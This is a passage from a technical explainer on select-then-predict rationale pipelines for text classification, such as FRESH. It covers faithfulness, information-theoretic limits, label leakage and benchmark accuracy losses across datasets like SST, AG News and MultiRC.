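# Select-then-predict pipelines for text classification and the accuracy they give up

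## How a select-then-predict pipeline works and how its accuracy price is measured

Text classification assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or business or sport for a news item. A select-then-predict pipeline splits this task between two components. The extractor selects a short snippet of the text, called the rationale, and the predictor, a separately trained classifier, assigns the label from the rationale alone. The rationale therefore shows which part of the text the label is based on. The pipeline tends to lose some accuracy because the predictor never receives the words that the extractor drops. Most controlled measurements of this loss date from 2020 to 2023 and concern models about the size of BERT, a language model with roughly a hundred million parameters that Google published in 2018.

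The reason for such a detour is that these models mix information between tokens (words or pieces of words). A Transformer, the type of network behind BERT and its successors, starts with one vector of numbers for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention replaces the vector at every position with a weighted blend of the vectors at all positions. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "superb" also carries information about the actors, the plot and a "not" at the start of the sentence. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of each input token remains in the vector at its own position. They found strong mixing from the third layer on, though the original token generally remained the largest single contributor.

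Heatmaps are a common way to explain a prediction. They colour each word by an importance score, such as its attention weight. That weight belongs to a position whose vector combines information from the whole text, so dark shading on "superb" need not mean that the word itself caused the prediction. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) consider such heatmaps misleading for this reason, and in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* they proposed the pipeline that has become the standard design.

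The heatmap lacks faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can be either without being the other. Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model arrived at it. They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help, since anyone able to tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly, but the tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

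Select-then-predict pipelines avoid the testing problem by giving the predictor only the rationale, which is always a subset of the input's words. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) required the rationale to be short and coherent, and to produce nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

### The FRESH procedure

Jain and colleagues named their design FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). It needs only labeled texts, without anyone marking which words matter.

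Training begins with the support model, an ordinary classifier that learns to predict the label from full texts. The pipeline uses only the importance scores derived from this model and discards its predictions. Any method of scoring importance will do. Jain and colleagues tried attention scores and gradients. For the attention scores, they took the second-to-last layer's attention weights from the start token to each word. BERT places this token in front of every text and uses its vector for the classification. They averaged the weights over BERT's parallel attention heads and summed them where BERT splits a word into pieces. Gradients measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each word's vector. Methods that treat the support model as a black box would also work, such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

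The scores are continuous, so the pipeline needs a rule for deciding which words to keep. Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring words, wherever they appear. Contiguous selection keeps the single span of k words with the highest total score. Jain and colleagues set k as a percentage of each text's length. For datasets with human-marked rationales, they used the average rationale length, rounded to the nearest 10%, and for the others they used 20%. They also tried fixing the total number of words kept across a whole dataset, letting the share vary between texts, and found about the same performance.

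A builder may next train a separate extractor, a tagging model that learns to reproduce the rule's choices from the text. In the plain version of FRESH, the rule itself is the extractor. In the FRESH experiments, a separate extractor brought no improvement when trained on the rule's output alone. But it can also learn from human-marked rationales, which helped slightly on one of the two datasets where Jain and colleagues tried it. In both versions, the builder then trains a new classifier, the predictor, on pairs of rationale and label, and tests it on rationales only.

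An invented 15-word review illustrates the two selection rules. At a rationale length of 20%, k is three. The scores are also invented and add up to one.

| | The | plot | drags | badly | in | places | but | the | acting | is | superb | and | the | ending | delightful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
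| Top-k | | | kept | | | | | | | | kept | | | | kept |
| Contiguous | | | | | | | | | kept | kept | kept | | | | |

Under top-k selection, the predictor receives "drags superb delightful", with a combined score of 0.52. Under contiguous selection, it receives "acting is superb", with a score of 0.31. This span reads like normal English but leaves out "delightful", the word with the second-highest score. It also scores only 0.02 more than "plot drags badly", at 0.29. If "plot" had scored 0.07 instead of 0.04, the predictor would have received only that complaint, even though the review is positive on balance.

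### What the guarantee covers

FRESH produces faithful rationales even though it relies on attention and gradient scores to select words. It was built because of doubts that such scores are faithful, but those doubts concern the support model, whose predictions nobody uses. The user gets an explanation of the predictor, which received only three words, however they were chosen. Poor scores therefore make the predictor inaccurate, but they don't make the rationale unfaithful. A pipeline that kept three words at random would be just as faithful by construction, but it would be almost useless.

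Accuracy is therefore the only way to tell a good selection from a bad one. When comparing predictors trained only on rationales, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, take the higher-scoring predictor to have the better rationales.

The guarantee is narrower than the word "faithful" may suggest. Jain and colleagues admit that their approach cannot readily explain why the extractor chose a particular rationale, and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses it. The predictor is itself a BERT model, so it can combine the words in the rationale as freely as it could those in the full text. Given "acting is superb" and the label "positive", nobody can tell whether the prediction depended on "superb" alone or on the whole phrase. This hardly matters with three words, but it matters a good deal with two hundred, and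 FRESH cannot prune a rationale further once the extractor has fixed it.

The choice of words also depends on the full text. The support model processed all 15 words of the review, so "drags badly" may have influenced the other words' scores and helped determine which three reached the predictor. A pipeline is therefore faithful by construction only in the sense that words outside the rationale cannot directly inform the predictor's output. They can still affect it indirectly, for example through label leakage, in which the predictor infers the label from which words were selected rather than from their meaning.

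How much this matters depends on what the user wants from the rationale. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and deciding whether to trust its advice. A developer who is debugging wants to know whether the system picked the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, and a pipeline seems well suited to showing this. Jacovi and Goldberg object that the selecting component may in effect choose the label based on one passage, then pass on a different passage that leads the predictor to the same label. If "delightful" drove the scores in the invented review but "acting is superb" was passed on, a developer who studied those three words would be looking in the wrong place. In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against taking any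 method's "inherent interpretability" on trust. With FRESH, anyone can verify in the code that the predictor receives only the rationale, but further claims about how the system reasons need separate evidence.

### Pipelines with marked evidence, and joint training

The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), by Anand, Lyu and colleagues, credits the first pipeline of this form to a paper that predates FRESH, *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), by Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues. Their system takes the full report of a clinical trial, about 4,200 words on average, and a prompt that names a treatment, a comparator and an outcome. It predicts whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Lehman and colleagues hired doctors to write the prompts, answer them and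 mark the passages supporting each answer. A sentence tagger learned from those marks which sentences contain evidence, and an independent classifier predicted the answer from the tagged sentences alone. The tagger needs the marks to learn, and Anand and colleagues note that most pipelines do too. FRESH doesn't need them because it takes its targets from the support model's scores.

Lehman and colleagues used logistic regression and small recurrent networks rather than BERT, and their results show how much the measured loss depends on which models are compared. They report macro F1, the average over classes of F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Their better neural pipeline scored 0.417, while a plain network that read the whole article scored 0.440 and the best network with attention scored 0.520. With logistic regression, however, the pipeline scored 0.423 and the full-text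 version 0.388. The neural classifier scored 0.739 when it received the passages that the doctors had marked, so reading only a small part of articles of this length was no handicap in itself. The neural pipeline fell behind because its tagger often failed to find the right part.

In 2016, Lei and colleagues instead trained the selector and predictor together, using only the final label and penalties for keeping many words or scattered ones. Because keeping a word is a yes-or-no choice, training has to sample possible selections and average the resulting gradients. Jain and colleagues found that this made the results vary from run to run and depend heavily on the settings. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still describes a "chicken and egg" dilemma, in which the selector needs guidance from a competent predictor and the predictor needs good selections to become competent.

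Chrysostomou and Aletras count both kinds as select-then-predict models, but "pipeline" refers only to the separately trained kind. Pipelines are still in use. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), for example, pairs a sentence extractor with a separate classifier and tests whether the rationales alone can match a model given the full report.

### The accuracy price

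The answer to that question is a difference between two scores. The comparison classifier, trained and tested on whole texts, is the full-input model, and the accuracy price is its score minus the predictor's score on the same test set, in percentage points:

accuracy price = 100 × (score of the full-input model − score of the predictor)

A negative accuracy price means the predictor did better. For example, the price was −3.5 points for Lehman and colleagues' logistic regression. The score is macro F1 in most of the studies.

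Points alone can mislead, because they leave out how good the full-input model was to begin with. On AG News, a set of short news items, the best FRESH predictor scored 0.91 and the full-input model 0.94. The price is three points, which sounds slight, but errors rise from about six in a hundred to nine, half as many again. A fall from 0.68 to 0.65 would also cost three points, yet errors would rise only from 32 to 35, or by about a tenth. For an office that has to correct every misfiled item by hand, the relative rise in errors is the figure that changes the workload. (One minus macro F1 is not exactly an error rate, but where the classes are of equal size, as in AG News, the two usually lie close together.)

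The accuracy loss also differs from sufficiency, which is how far the probability of a model's full-text prediction falls when the same model is given only the rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, adopted this measure for testing explanations. If the model was trained only on full texts, part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. The predictor in FRESH is trained on snippets from the start, so its accuracy loss reflects how much the missing words matter to a classifier trained to work without them.

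### Five recurring datasets

The five English datasets that Jain and colleagues used to test FRESH appear in much of the later work. Lengths are averages in tokens, and the rationale lengths come from the main FRESH experiments.

| Dataset | Task | Text length | Rationale length | What the predictor receives besides the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is a sentence positive or negative? | 17 | 20%, about 3 tokens | Nothing |
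| AG News | Is a news item about science, sport, business or the world? | 30 | 20%, about 6 tokens | Nothing |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment increase, decrease or not significantly change an outcome, against a comparator? | 349 (abstracts only) | 10%, about 35 tokens | The treatment, the comparator and the outcome |
| Movies | Is a film review positive or negative? | 728 | 30%, about 220 tokens | A fixed seven-token query |
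| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true or false? | 297 | 20%, about 60 tokens | The question and the proposed answer |

Rationale lengths in percent are hard to compare across these rows because the texts differ so much in length. Twenty percent of an SST sentence is three tokens, barely enough for a negation and the adjective it negates, while 30% of a film review is a long paragraph. For Movies, human marks cover 9% of the average training review but 31% of the average test review, because DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for the later part of the dataset. The 30% length used in FRESH matches the test reviews.

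ERASER and FRESH use Lehman and colleagues' Evidence Inference corpus for quite different tasks. ERASER uses the full articles, which average 4,761 tokens, while FRESH uses a subset with only the abstracts as text, so scores from the two versions should not be compared.

The extractor never shortens the text listed in the last column, even though that text can hint at the answer. When Lehman and colleagues gave their network only the prompt, without the article, it scored 0.472, while the plain network given both scored 0.440. Certain treatments tend to go with significant findings, so the prompt already hints at the answer. When the prompt or question reveals much of the answer, a small loss of accuracy is weaker evidence that the rationale is good. This problem doesn't arise in SST or AG News, or in Movies, where the query is the same for every review.

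### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Subtracting the predictor's accuracy from the full-input model's accuracy isolates the effect of the missing words only if the two models are identical except for the text they receive. They need the same pretrained encoder, fine-tuning, number of random seeds and limit on input length.

Full-text scores can differ widely between papers, even on the same dataset with the same encoder. *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) followed Jain and colleagues in using SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, for Evidence Inference and RoBERTa, another BERT variant, for MultiRC. Its full-text models scored 0.82 and 0.76 on these two datasets, while those of Jain and colleagues scored 0.73 and 0.68. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers of each encoder because they had limited computing resources, which may explain part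 of the gap. Subtracting the score of one paper's predictor from that of the other paper's full-text model would misstate the accuracy loss by eight or nine points.

The random seed sets the starting point of training, and runs that differ only in their seed can score very differently. On Evidence Inference, with attention scores and contiguous selection, the FRESH predictor scored between 0.59 and 0.73 over five seeds. The average full-text score was 0.73, so a study with a single run could have reported a loss of 14 points or no loss at all.

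BERT's input limit can distort the measured accuracy loss without anyone noticing. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the average film review in Movies is longer. If a study cuts the review at 512 tokens for the full-input model but lets the extractor search all of it, the full-input model has less text to work with and the measured loss comes out too low. Jain and colleagues avoided cutting longer texts by letting neighbouring tokens share position numbers. For Movies, they encoded each review in stretches of 512 tokens and combined the results.

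Even in a fair comparison, the size of the test set limits how precisely the accuracy loss can be measured. The Movies test set has 199 reviews, so a one-point drop is about two reviews, and a score of 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. AG News has 7,600 test items, so the same score has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

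## What information theory predicts about the price

A rationale cannot carry more information about the label than the text it comes from. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality. Let X be the text, Y its label and R the rationale that the extractor computes from X. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowledge of X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the extractor works from the text alone, without access to the label, then

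I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X)

The same holds for accuracy, because anyone who has the full text can run the extractor on it, apply the predictor to the result and get exactly the labels that the pipeline gives. The best possible predictor on full texts is therefore at least as good as the best possible predictor on rationales, whether the score is accuracy or macro F1. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove a similar result for the average log-probability of the correct label when an ideal predictor reads only the values of the selected inputs. By this measure, no selection scores higher than the full text, and a selection matches it only if the selected words give the same label probabilities as the full text.

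Accuracy is a coarser measure than information, so a snippet can lose information about the label without lowering accuracy. Suppose the full text makes "positive" 95% likely for half of a set of reviews and 65% likely for the other half, while the snippet makes it 80% likely for all of them. The best guess is "positive" every time, so accuracy is 80% with or without the rest of the text, even though the snippet no longer separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) therefore treats explanations as communication channels and measures the information that passes through them.

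### Why real pipelines can still beat the full-input model

Jain and colleagues call the full-text score an upper bound on their pipelines' performance. This is provably true for ideal predictors, but it is only an expectation for trained models and can fail for several reasons.

One reason removing text can help is the shortage of training data. The Movies dataset has only 1,999 reviews, and they are long, so many words coincide with one label by chance. For example, an actor's name may occur mostly in favourable reviews, and a full-input model can learn to rely on it. The coincidence would disappear with unlimited data, but with so few reviews, an extractor that drops the name may improve the predictor.

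Distracting text can do similar harm. A favourable review of a war film may spend three paragraphs on massacres. An ideal predictor would weight them correctly, but a trained one may not. Puli and colleagues cite an experiment on retinal images in which small selections scored higher than the full input. They attribute this to misestimated models, which may estimate uncertainty poorly or rely on shortcuts in the data.

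The inequality compares R with the untruncated X, so it does not apply to a study that truncates X for the full-input model alone.

The gains from reading less can be large. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained an extractor and predictor jointly with an objective that favours short but informative rationales. For comparison, they also trained BERT on human-marked rationales. This model scored 85.9 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, against 65.6 for the full-context model. The comparison is imperfect because the full-context model received only one window of each long document, picked for its overlap with the question. Annotators also mark the passages that support the correct answer, so their marks may reveal something about the label that no extractor could compute from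 the text.

### Three parts of the price

The accuracy price combines several losses, and different experiments isolate them. Five scores are needed to separate them:

- F\*, the best possible score on full texts
- B, the best possible score on k words of each text, if somebody chose those words as well as possible
- S, the best possible score on the k words that the extractor actually chose
- P, the score of the trained predictor
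- F, the score of the trained full-input model

The distance from the ideal full-text score to the trained predictor then splits as follows:

F\* − P = (F\* − B) + (B − S) + (S − P)

The length loss, F\* − B, is what even the best snippet of k words leaves out. The selection loss, B − S, is what the extractor misses of that snippet. The learning loss, S − P, arises because the predictor learns imperfectly from fragments. Since the comparison model is imperfect too, the measured figure is

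accuracy price = length loss + selection loss + learning loss − (F\* − F)

A negative price means that the gap between the full-input model's score and its own ideal score is larger than the sum of the three losses. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which applies only to the ideal scores.

The length loss can't be measured directly on real texts because there are too many possible selections to test. Keeping 60 tokens of a 297-token MultiRC passage, for example, allows more than 10<sup>60</sup> of them. Experimenters instead approximate the loss by gradually lengthening the rationale while keeping the method fixed, or by replacing the extractor's choice with human-marked rationales of similar length.

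To isolate the selection loss, an experimenter changes the extractor while keeping the length and the predictor's training fixed. Lehman and colleagues did roughly this when they gave their classifier the passages doctors had marked instead of those the tagger chose. Changing the extractor may also change the learning loss, however, because phrases may be easier to learn from than scattered words.

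A test for the learning loss keeps the rationales the same and changes the predictor to a larger model, the same model trained on more texts, or a person who labels the same rationales. If the score rises, the rationales held more information than the first predictor had learned to use.

### A toy example

Suppose every review consists of "the movie was", then "really" or "not", then "good" or "bad". The two adjectives are equally common, and "not" precedes each of them 20% of the time. The label follows the plain meaning, so "not bad" counts as positive. A model that reads all five words can reach 100% accuracy.

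An extractor that always keeps only the adjective allows 80% accuracy, because the adjective points to the wrong label whenever "not" precedes it. The pipeline therefore loses 20 points, all of it length loss. The loss looks worse in bits, because the label is worth one bit and the adjective alone provides only about 0.28. With two words, the extractor can keep the adjective and the word before it, which raises accuracy to 100%.

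Suppose the extractor reads the whole review, works out the label, and keeps "the" if the review is positive and "movie" if it is negative. The predictor learns this code from its training pairs and reaches 100% accuracy at k = 1, where choosing a word as evidence for the label would lose 20 points. The rationale is faithful by construction, but neither word describes the film.

This is the crudest form of label leakage, and it means that a small accuracy loss does not prove that the rationale contains good evidence. In a milder form, the extractor keeps "not" wherever it occurs and the adjective otherwise, which seems reasonable because "not" is the most surprising word in the review. But the predictor now receives "good" only from reviews without a negation, so "good" always means positive. It has to guess only when it receives "not", which happens in 20% of reviews, so its accuracy is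 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%. The accuracy loss is half what it would be without leakage, because the absence of "not" from the rationale reveals its absence from the review.

| Words kept | k | Accuracy of a predictor trained on these rationales | Accuracy price | Accuracy of a reader who does not know the selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective | 1 | 80% | 20 points | 80% |
| The adjective and the word before it | 2 | 100% | 0 points | 100% |
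| "Not" where it occurs, otherwise the adjective | 1 | 90% | 10 points | 90% |
| "The" if positive, "movie" if negative | 1 | 100% | 0 points | 50% |

The three-part split therefore has to define B as the best score from selections whose choice reveals nothing beyond the words themselves. If codes were allowed, one word would be enough for any two-way label, so B would equal F\* and the length loss would be zero for every text. Under this definition, a leaking extractor can have a negative selection loss. It is −20 points for the code with "the" and "movie", and −10 for the preference for "not".

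### Formal results on label leakage

Joint training favors the crude code. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems that train the extractor and predictor together, with a penalty on the number of features kept. A feature is a word, a pixel or any other piece of the input. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal joint system keeps at most one feature of each input. The extractor classifies the input and passes the result to the predictor through its choice of feature. When the label is uncertain, different combinations of features can represent different probabilities.

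The proof describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Training came close on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A joint method called L2X kept one pixel of each image, and its predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model given the full image. By the usual measure, discarding 783 of 784 pixels reduced accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

Jethani and colleagues expose such codes by training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections in which each feature has a 50% chance of being kept. A random selection reveals nothing about the label, so EVAL-X can learn only from the features themselves. It is the reader in the last column of the toy table. Given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X scored 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor scored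 75.0% and EVAL-X scored 54.0%.

In the toy table, this evaluator detects the encoding in "the" and "movie" but misses it in the preference for "not", which it scores at 90%, higher than the honest choice of the adjective. Puli and colleagues give a definition that distinguishes these cases. What we call label leakage here, they call encoding, and they reserve "label leakage" for explanation methods that have access to the observed label. For a set of positions v, let x<sub>v</sub> be the words at those positions, and let E<sub>v</sub> be 1 if the extractor chose exactly v and 0 otherwise. A selection encodes if, for some choices that really occur, Y still depends on E<sub>v</sub> once x<sub>v</sub> is known.

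A rule encodes when the kept words alone don't determine whether the extractor would have chosen them, and knowing that it did choose them changes the probability of the label. In the toy example, a review whose last word is "good" is positive with 80% probability. Knowing that the extractor kept "good" because there was no "not" raises the probability to 100%, so the rule encodes. An extractor that always keeps the same positions never encodes.

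With this definition, Puli and colleagues prove that any selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score is free of encoding. But they also prove that when selections must be short, an encoding selection can score higher than a non-encoding one, as in the toy table. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information that E<sub>v</sub> adds about the label. For any given pair of an encoding and a non-encoding selection, a large enough penalty gives the non-encoding one the higher score. In practice, both terms are estimates from trained models, so the guarantee is weaker than in the theorem.

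*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed on film reviews that longer rationales make leakage harder to detect. Its extractor took the label that a BERT classifier had predicted and kept the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, using nothing else about how the classifier had reached its prediction. One such word was always enough to recover the predicted label. The EVAL-X evaluator scored 61.5% on single words, 83.7% on ten and 92.4% on a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. A hundred words typical of positive reviews look positive to any reader, who cannot tell from them that the extractor left out the complaints.

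### How far this applies to FRESH

The proofs about joint training do not cover FRESH, because the support model's training does not depend on how well the predictor does later. That training does not favor keeping "the" as a code for positive reviews, so such a code would have to arise by accident.

That removes the incentive to leak the label, but leakage is still possible because the support model's importance scores may reflect the label it predicts from the full text. If it classifies a mixed review as positive and then scores "superb" and "delightful" above "drags badly", the rationale conveys the predicted label as well as two words of evidence. Hsia and colleagues deliberately built a rule that does much the same. The proofs leave open whether attention or gradient scores behave this way, and how often, so this has to be tested empirically.

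FRESH's predictor can also learn to read any predictions encoded in the choice of text. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains a model on masked inputs. They do not discuss FRESH, but its predictor also trains on selected text. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections instead.

Requiring the selected words to be consecutive reduces the number of ways a selector can encode the label in its choice of words, but does not eliminate them. In a 15-word text, there are 455 ways to select any three words and 13 ways to select three consecutive words, while encoding a two-way label requires only two distinguishable selections.

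The support model is trained on the correct label of every training text. If it has memorised some of them, its rationales may contain more information about the label on the training set than on the test set, and the predictor would learn to rely on a signal that is weaker at test time. This would probably increase the accuracy loss. Test labels never enter the pipeline, so the data processing inequality still holds on the test set. A builder could avoid the mismatch by scoring each training text with a support model trained on the other texts.

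Puli and colleagues list FRESH among the evaluations that fail to detect encoding, but their proof covers a procedure that predicts the label from the words the extractor left out, whereas the predictor of Jain and colleagues uses the words it kept. Their example still shows that FRESH can miss encoding. Take three fair coin flips, a, b and c, and a label that agrees with a 90% of the time when c is heads and with b 90% of the time when c is tails. An extractor that uses c to choose between a and b, and passes on only the chosen flip, allows 90% accuracy, as much as all three flips together. No accuracy is lost, but the user never learns that c mattered. Always passing on a would allow only 70%.

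Some tests suggest that this subtler leakage survives when the components are trained separately. Jethani and colleagues let REAL-X keep several features in their synthetic data, and reported that it always kept the one that played the role of c, while the joint methods often dropped it. Puli and colleagues let it keep only one feature, on images made of four patches in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X always chose the animal picture that set the label and never showed the colour.

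They also asked Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, to classify short reviews and select the words that mattered. Each review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap them. The prompt told the model to include every word it had based its selection on. On more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Nobody had trained Llama 3 to help a predictor, so the leak can occur without joint training. However, the reviews came from a template built to provoke the leak, and FRESH selects words by attention scores rather than by prompting a language model, so the result shows only that FRESH could leak in this way.

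Jain and colleagues report accuracy, its variation between runs and human judgements of the rationales, but they don't test for leakage. The obvious test is to give FRESH rationales to an evaluator trained on random selections. A large drop in accuracy would suggest a code, though part of the drop could occur because learning from every possible selection is harder. A small drop would prove little for Movies, where FRESH keeps about 220 tokens, because the words chosen by Hsia and colleagues went undetected at less than half that length. Having people label texts from the rationales alone is another check on crude codes, because they haven't studied rationales paired with labels and would have no reason to read "the" as praise.

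## Benchmark experiments: the price task by task

Jain and colleagues used the same design to measure the loss in accuracy on all five datasets. They combined two importance methods, attention and gradients, with two selection methods, top-k and contiguous, to make four versions of FRESH. They ran each version with five random seeds. The scores below are macro F1 on the test sets, and the rationales keep between 10% and 30% of the text.

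| Dataset | Full-input model | Best of the four versions | Accuracy price (points) | Attention with top-k | Accuracy price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.90 | 0.81 (attention, either selection rule) | 9 | 0.81 | 9 |
| AG News | 0.94 | 0.91 (attention, top-k) | 3 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.73 | 0.68 (attention, contiguous) | 5 | 0.66 | 7 |
| Movies | 0.95 | 0.94 (attention with top-k, or gradients with contiguous) | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
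| MultiRC | 0.68 | 0.67 (gradients, contiguous) | 1 | 0.63 | 5 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH performs nearly as well as the full-text model. That is fair for Movies, but on SST the error rate rises from about 10% to 19%.

The third column also understates the drop in score, because it uses the best recipe for each dataset, picked after the test scores are known. The average drop over the five datasets is 3.8 points with these winners and 5.0 points with attention and top-k on every dataset. Attention with top-k is still the best of the four recipes on average, and the worst loses 9.0 points. On Evidence Inference, the choice between the two attention versions is mostly luck, since the two-point gap is small compared with the variation between seeds. On MultiRC, gradients with contiguous selection did consistently better than attention with top-k, with the weakest of its five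 runs scoring 0.66 against 0.64 for the other recipe's strongest. A builder could probably have found this out on development data, so the one-point drop is attainable on MultiRC, but only by trying several importance methods.

A model that scores only slightly above random guessing has few points to lose when most of the text is removed. Guessing between two labels gives a macro F1 of about 0.50, and the full-input model for MultiRC scored only 18 points higher. Attention with top-k lost five of those 18 points, or more than a quarter. On SST it lost nine points out of 40, a slightly smaller share, and on AG News, where guessing scores about 0.25, it lost three out of 69. As a share of the full-input model's lead over guessing, the loss on MultiRC is the largest of the five tasks under the fixed recipe, although it looks like one of the smallest in the column of winners.

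### The jointly trained competitors

Jain and colleagues rebuilt two joint methods with the same BERT encoders. The method of Lei and colleagues scored slightly higher than FRESH on AG News, at 0.92, but its better version reached only 0.74 on SST, 0.53 on Evidence Inference, 0.87 on Movies and 0.64 on MultiRC. The second method, by Bastings and colleagues, uses a differentiable approximation instead of sampling selections. It scored at most 0.60 on SST, 0.77 on AG News, 0.50 on Evidence Inference and 0.44 on MultiRC.

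The runs behind these averages varied widely. With top-k selection on SST, the five runs of Lei and colleagues' method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The best beat every FRESH run, and the worst did no better than guessing. Joint training can therefore find good rationales, but not reliably. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the sampling and to the two penalty weights, for which they tried 20 settings per dataset. Both joint methods also tended to end up keeping the whole text or none of it.

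The comparison somewhat disadvantages the joint methods. To equalise the lengths, Jain and colleagues cut these methods' rationales to k words at test time, so the predictors may have received shorter input than they had trained on. They also suspect that the second method's approximation, which tends to blank out word vectors, works badly when most of the encoder is frozen. Some of the printed averages can't be right. For the second method on AG News, the reported average is 0.77 and the runs range from 0.18 to 0.78, but five such runs can't average more than 0.66, so the reported figure may be a median.

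Joint training with BERT was still causing problems five years later. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared BERT with a small recurrent network in the framework of Lei and colleagues, using beer reviews with human-marked rationales. The F1 score for overlap between the selected and marked words was 32.0 with BERT and 41.8 with the small network. For 48% of the test reviews, the BERT predictor gave the right label from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30% punctuation and function words, such as articles and prepositions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT mixing information between tokens, which makes the vectors of different words so similar by the last layer that the selector can hardly tell them apart.

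Yuan and colleagues address this by selecting words at the seventh of BERT's twelve layers and using the remaining five for prediction. The system labels hotel reviews with 98.3% accuracy from about 13% of the words. They compare it only with other systems that select rationales, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by selecting words first. It is also doubtful whether the rationales are faithful by construction. The upper layers seem to receive the selected words' vectors from the lower ones, and after seven layers those vectors also contain information from the dropped words.

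### Stronger full-text models

The full-text models in the FRESH experiment were weak on Evidence Inference and MultiRC, which casts doubt on the accuracy losses measured on those tasks. Compared with the stronger full-text models of Chrysostomou and Aletras, the FRESH predictors that used attention and top-k would have lost 16 points instead of seven on Evidence Inference, and 13 instead of five on MultiRC.

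But a fair comparison has to give the predictor the better training too. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained FRESH predictors, using attention scores, top-k selection and the same rationale lengths. They replaced Movies with SemEval, a set of tweets labeled positive, negative or neutral. The tweets average 20 tokens, so a 20% rationale has about four. Scores are averaged over three seeds.

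| Dataset | Full-input model | FRESH predictor | Accuracy price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.91 | 0.83 | 8 |
| AG News | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| MultiRC | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1 |
| SemEval | 0.58 | 0.48 | 10 |

The pipeline gave up less accuracy in the study with stronger baselines. Between the two studies, the predictor gained 16 points on Evidence Inference and 12 on MultiRC, more than the full-input models did. One possible reason is that BERT-type encoders are pretrained on running text, so a predictor has to adapt more to scattered words than a full-input model does to ordinary sentences. Jain and colleagues made only two of the twelve layers trainable, which limited how much their predictor could adapt. If this explanation is right, the extra loss in the FRESH experiment was learning loss, meaning that the selected words contained the information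 but the predictor didn't learn to use it.

The two studies also used different learning rates, however, and Chrysostomou and Aletras took attention weights from the last layer, while Jain and colleagues took them from the second-to-last. A better-trained support model may also choose better words. No experiment changed only the number of trainable layers. Still, the small accuracy losses on Evidence Inference and MultiRC are not caused by weak full-text models, since the losses shrink further when all the models are trained better.

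On SST, full-text scores differ by one point between the studies, and the select-then-predict pipeline loses eight or nine points in both. The ten-point loss on SemEval is more serious than it looks, because the full-text model scores only about 25 points above random guessing among three labels.

### Does it matter which words the extractor picks?

Chrysostomou and Aletras ran these experiments to test a change in how the support model learns. They suspected that its attention would identify important words better if training encouraged it to focus on words that stand out in the text regardless of the task. To find such words, they used TextRank, an older keyword extraction method that doesn't use the labels. TextRank links any two word pieces that occur within a few words of each other, then scores each piece by its links, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pieces.

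They then added a penalty, which they call salience loss, to the training objective of the support model:

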